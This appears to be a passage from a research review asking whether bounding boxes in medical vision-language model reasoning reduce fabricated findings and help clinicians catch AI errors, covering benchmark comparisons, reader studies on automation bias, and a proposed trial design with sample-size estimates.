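The comparison between MedCausalX and the other models is much weaker evidence for the boxes, because MedCausalX also differs in its training data, its correction of a draft, and its rewards. The GRPO rewards cover the answer, the format, and whether each step follows from the one before, as judged by GPT-4o. None of them scores the boxes. Adding the reward for consistent steps raised average accuracy from 73.0%, when only the answer counted, to 81.2%, when the two had equal weight. But a model that reports an effusion that isn't there and then reasons correctly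 from it could still earn that reward.

Lin and colleagues removed several components in turn, but never removed only the boxes. They scored those versions on the wording and localization of X-ray reports and did not measure their hallucination rates. The drop in the hallucination rate could therefore come from any part of the system.

The flawed training examples don't work as a shuffled-box control either. For some of them, the group shifted boxes by up to 50 pixels and resized them by up to 20%, but kept only those with an IoU above 0.7 with the original. These boxes would still count as correct at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

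The hallucination rate is a share of claims, so true remarks about normal anatomy can lower it. MedCausalX writes long outputs, about 850 tokens during GRPO. When asked how many lungs an X-ray shows, it describes the heart, the diaphragm and the blood vessels before answering "2". The paper doesn't report how long the other models' outputs were, how many fabrications each output contained, or how many real findings each model missed.

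Some of the model's statements about boxed regions also go beyond what the image can show. In one example, the box marks the top of the stomach on an abdominal image, and the accompanying text mentions a change in the type of cells lining it. The anatomy is correct, but the change is visible only under a microscope, so this detail can't have come from the boxed region.

### Which comparisons are missing

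The table lists which of the earlier checks each project ran.

| System | Compared with text-only reasoning | Shuffled-box control | Fabricated findings counted | Dependence on the region tested | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-GCoT | No | No | No | No | Everyday photographs |
| GEMeX-RMCoT | No | No | No | No | Chest X-rays |
| MedGround-R1 | Yes, for localization only | No | No | No | Chest X-rays, CT |
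| MedCLM | No | No | No | No | X-rays, CT, MRI and others |
| MedGround | No, the task has no reasoning | No | No | No | Ultrasound, microscopy, skin, CT |
| MedCausalX | Yes, but with different training | No | Yes | No | Eight types of medical image |
| Step-CoT | Has no boxes | Has no boxes | No | No | Chest X-rays |

These results support the claim that training on boxes improves localization, sometimes by a wide margin. They also suggest that structured reasoning can make answers more accurate, with or without boxes. They don't show that boxes reduce fabricated findings, because the one project that counted fabrications changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of boxes. Among the systems covered earlier, S-Chain had text-only and shuffled-box versions, Localize-before-Answer measured false disease reports, and MedLVR tested dependence on the region, but none did all three.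 All seven systems in the table date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may have filled some of these gaps.

GEMeX-RMCoT could fill several of them without new annotation. Researchers could delete the coordinates from its 206,071 examples to make a text-only version with otherwise identical reasoning, and swap boxes between regions to make the shuffled control. They could then train a model on each version and count each model's fabricated and missed findings.

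## Whether boxes help clinicians notice a model's errors

Boxes could make a model safer to use by helping clinicians catch more of its errors, even if it fabricates findings just as often. A test of this should show clinicians the model's advice with and without boxes, and score their final diagnoses separately for correct and incorrect advice.

A box can expose an error when it marks the wrong place. If the model reports an effusion on the left but boxes the sharp costophrenic angle on the right, a clinician can see at once that something is wrong. But a box can also make a false statement more convincing. If the model calls a normal heart enlarged and draws an accurate box around it, a hurried reader could take the box as evidence that the heart is enlarged.

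Misplaced boxes are still common, so they may expose many errors today, but as models get better at localization, a larger share of their remaining errors will come with plausible boxes. A box may also not mark the region the model used to reach its answer, and then the clinician can learn little from it about how the model went wrong. If the model misses a finding, it usually draws no box for the clinician to check.

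### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Boxes can make clinicians more accurate overall but worse at catching the model's errors. In this invented example, clinicians read 100 cases with advice from a model that is right on 80 of them.

| Correct final diagnoses | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without boxes | 68 (85%) | 12 (60%) | 80% |
| With boxes | 76 (95%) | 8 (40%) | 84% |

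The boxes raise overall accuracy by 4 points, but the clinicians now overcome only 8 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12. If *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, and Δ<sub>right</sub> and Δ<sub>wrong</sub> are the changes in the clinicians' accuracy when the model is right and wrong, the overall change is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4 \text{ points}$$

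If the model were right only 60% of the time, the same boxes would lower overall accuracy by 2 points. A trial in which the model is rarely wrong can therefore make boxes look more helpful than they would be with a less accurate model.

A similar trade-off appeared in a study of text citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

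The researchers also used two measures that cover only cases in which following the model would change the result. Higher values are better for both. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians who were wrong at first switched to the model's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often physicians who were right at first kept their answer when the model was wrong.

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
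|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When citations seemed to support a model's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This doesn't prove that the citations misled them, because physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its citations more favorably, and no group saw the answers without citations. Boxes could have a similar effect, though a clinician can check a box against the image immediately.

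### Marked regions with correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested arrows instead of boxes. They gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis, and analyzed six of the cases. Half of each physician's X-rays had arrows pointing to the evidence. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 points among internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists gained 3.41 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

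All of the advice was correct, so the researchers counted physicians as accurate whenever they agreed with it. The arrows could therefore have produced the same gain by helping physicians see the disease or only by making them trust the advice more. Gaube and colleagues point out that such explanations still need to be tested with incorrect advice.

### Marked regions with wrong advice

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct comparison of boxes with no boxes. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists believed they were testing real AI systems, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. Six radiologists took part,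 but the analysis excludes one who realized the AI systems were not real.

The table shows the radiologists' error rates on those 12 cases. In some sessions, they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another they believed it would not.

| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" (4 cases) | Unneeded follow-ups when the AI said "abnormal" (8 cases) |
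|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result deleted from the file, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept in the file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result kept in the file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists missed fewer of these four cancers when they saw the supposed AI's results with boxes than when they saw the same results without them (*p* = 0.04), but the difference was only two or three of 20 readings. A misplaced box can't have exposed the AI's errors, because the AI drew boxes only on images it called abnormal, and it had called these four normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for images without boxes. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last.

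The false alarms are a better test of whether a misplaced box exposes an error, because in these cases the box marked a suspicious region in a patient without a nodule or mass. The radiologists still recommended follow-up in 80.5% of these readings, compared with 86.0% without boxes. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.19), so it doesn't support the paper's claim that boxes reduce false positives. There was also no sign that the boxes made the false alarms more convincing, although 40 readings per condition are too few to rule that out. When the AI correctly reported an abnormality, the radiologists recommended follow-up more often with the box than without it.

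False marks may be most dangerous for inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without software that marks aneurysms. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. Inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% without the software to 23.3% with it, while those of very experienced readers did not change. No group received the software's result without the marks, so the study can't show how much of this effect came from the marks.

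Studies of heatmaps have had mixed results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned radiologists to read 50 chest X-rays with either an AI score alone or the same score and a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without the heatmap and 83.8% with it. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites this experiment as evidence that heatmaps help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

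Other experiments have been less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. When the explanations prompted them to change a decision, 31% of the changes were for the worse or otherwise incorrect. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, of which five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

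### Adding a marked region to written explanations

The experiment most relevant to grounded reasoning tested text and marked regions separately and together. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with a short written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was wrong in 30% of cases.

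Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, readers given text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those given text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those given a heatmap alone. This is the best evidence that adding boxes to written reasoning might help clinicians catch errors.

The benefit depended on how factually correct the explanations were, as rated by three radiologists. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), and its poor explanations helped readers notice the error. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its explanations were largely accurate and led readers to agree. The experiment therefore offers some support for both mechanisms.

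When good explanations came with correct suggestions and poor ones with wrong suggestions, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When these pairings were reversed, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combination lowered it by 3.9 (*p* = 0.06). The combination was rated as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether the text or the heatmap misled readers.

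Readers' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. Kayser and colleagues found that 38.9% of readers ranked text alone first and only 6.7% ranked heatmaps first. Readers also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same image classifier.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about eight kinds of explanation. A box with a written report got the best ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and practical use, but 32% of the diagnoses participants made with it were false and another 20% were partly false. Across all methods, half the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. The survey included only one false AI diagnosis per method, so it can't reliably rank the methods by how well they expose errors.

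### Testing boxed reasoning steps

None of these studies showed clinicians a chain of thought with a box on each step. Most of the evidence on marked regions comes from older image classifiers or from advice that researchers wrote themselves. The explanations in *Fool Me Once?* came from a small vision-language model, but the model selected a finding first and then generated text to match. The heatmaps also applied to the whole suggestion, so readers could not match each sentence to a region.

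*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small reader study of a newer reasoning model, but without boxes. Two radiologists reported on 10 cases, first alone, then with a list of the model's findings, and finally with its full reasoning and a draft report. The average time for an abnormal case fell from about 5.5 minutes alone to 2.5 minutes with the full output, but by then the radiologists were seeing each case for the third time and could paste in the draft. They mostly agreed that the AI had not biased them toward incorrect conclusions, though readers can't always tell when advice has misled them. The study did not measure the accuracy of the final diagnoses.

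The same project has material for a better test. Myronenko and colleagues recorded radiologists reasoning aloud about 100 chest X-rays and let them draw a box for each thought, but did not use the boxes in training. The test could follow the design of *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which randomly assigned 101 physicians to no advice, a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or a chain of thought. Adding a group that sees the same chain of thought with boxes would isolate the effect of the boxes.

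The cases should include each way that a statement and its box can be right or wrong:

| Reasoning step | Box | What should happen if boxes are useful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "The left angle is blunted" | On the left angle | Readers accept the finding more often than with text alone |
| Correct: "The left angle is blunted" | On the right angle | Readers still accept the finding |
| False: "The heart is enlarged" | On the lung | Readers reject the finding more often |
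| False: "The heart is enlarged" | On the normal heart | Readers do not accept the finding more often |
| The model misses the effusion | None | Readers still find the effusion |

Researchers should take these cases from a model's real outputs and report the results for each row separately. To estimate the overall effect, they would weight each row's result by how often the model produces that combination. If a model rarely misplaces its boxes, readers would have few chances to benefit from the cases in the third row.

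Such a trial also needs many more model errors than existing trials had. If readers catch 60% of errors without boxes, the trial needs about 95 readings of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% with boxes, and about 385 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 50%. These figures assume independent readings, so a trial in which the same clinicians read many cases, or many clinicians read the same case, would usually need more.
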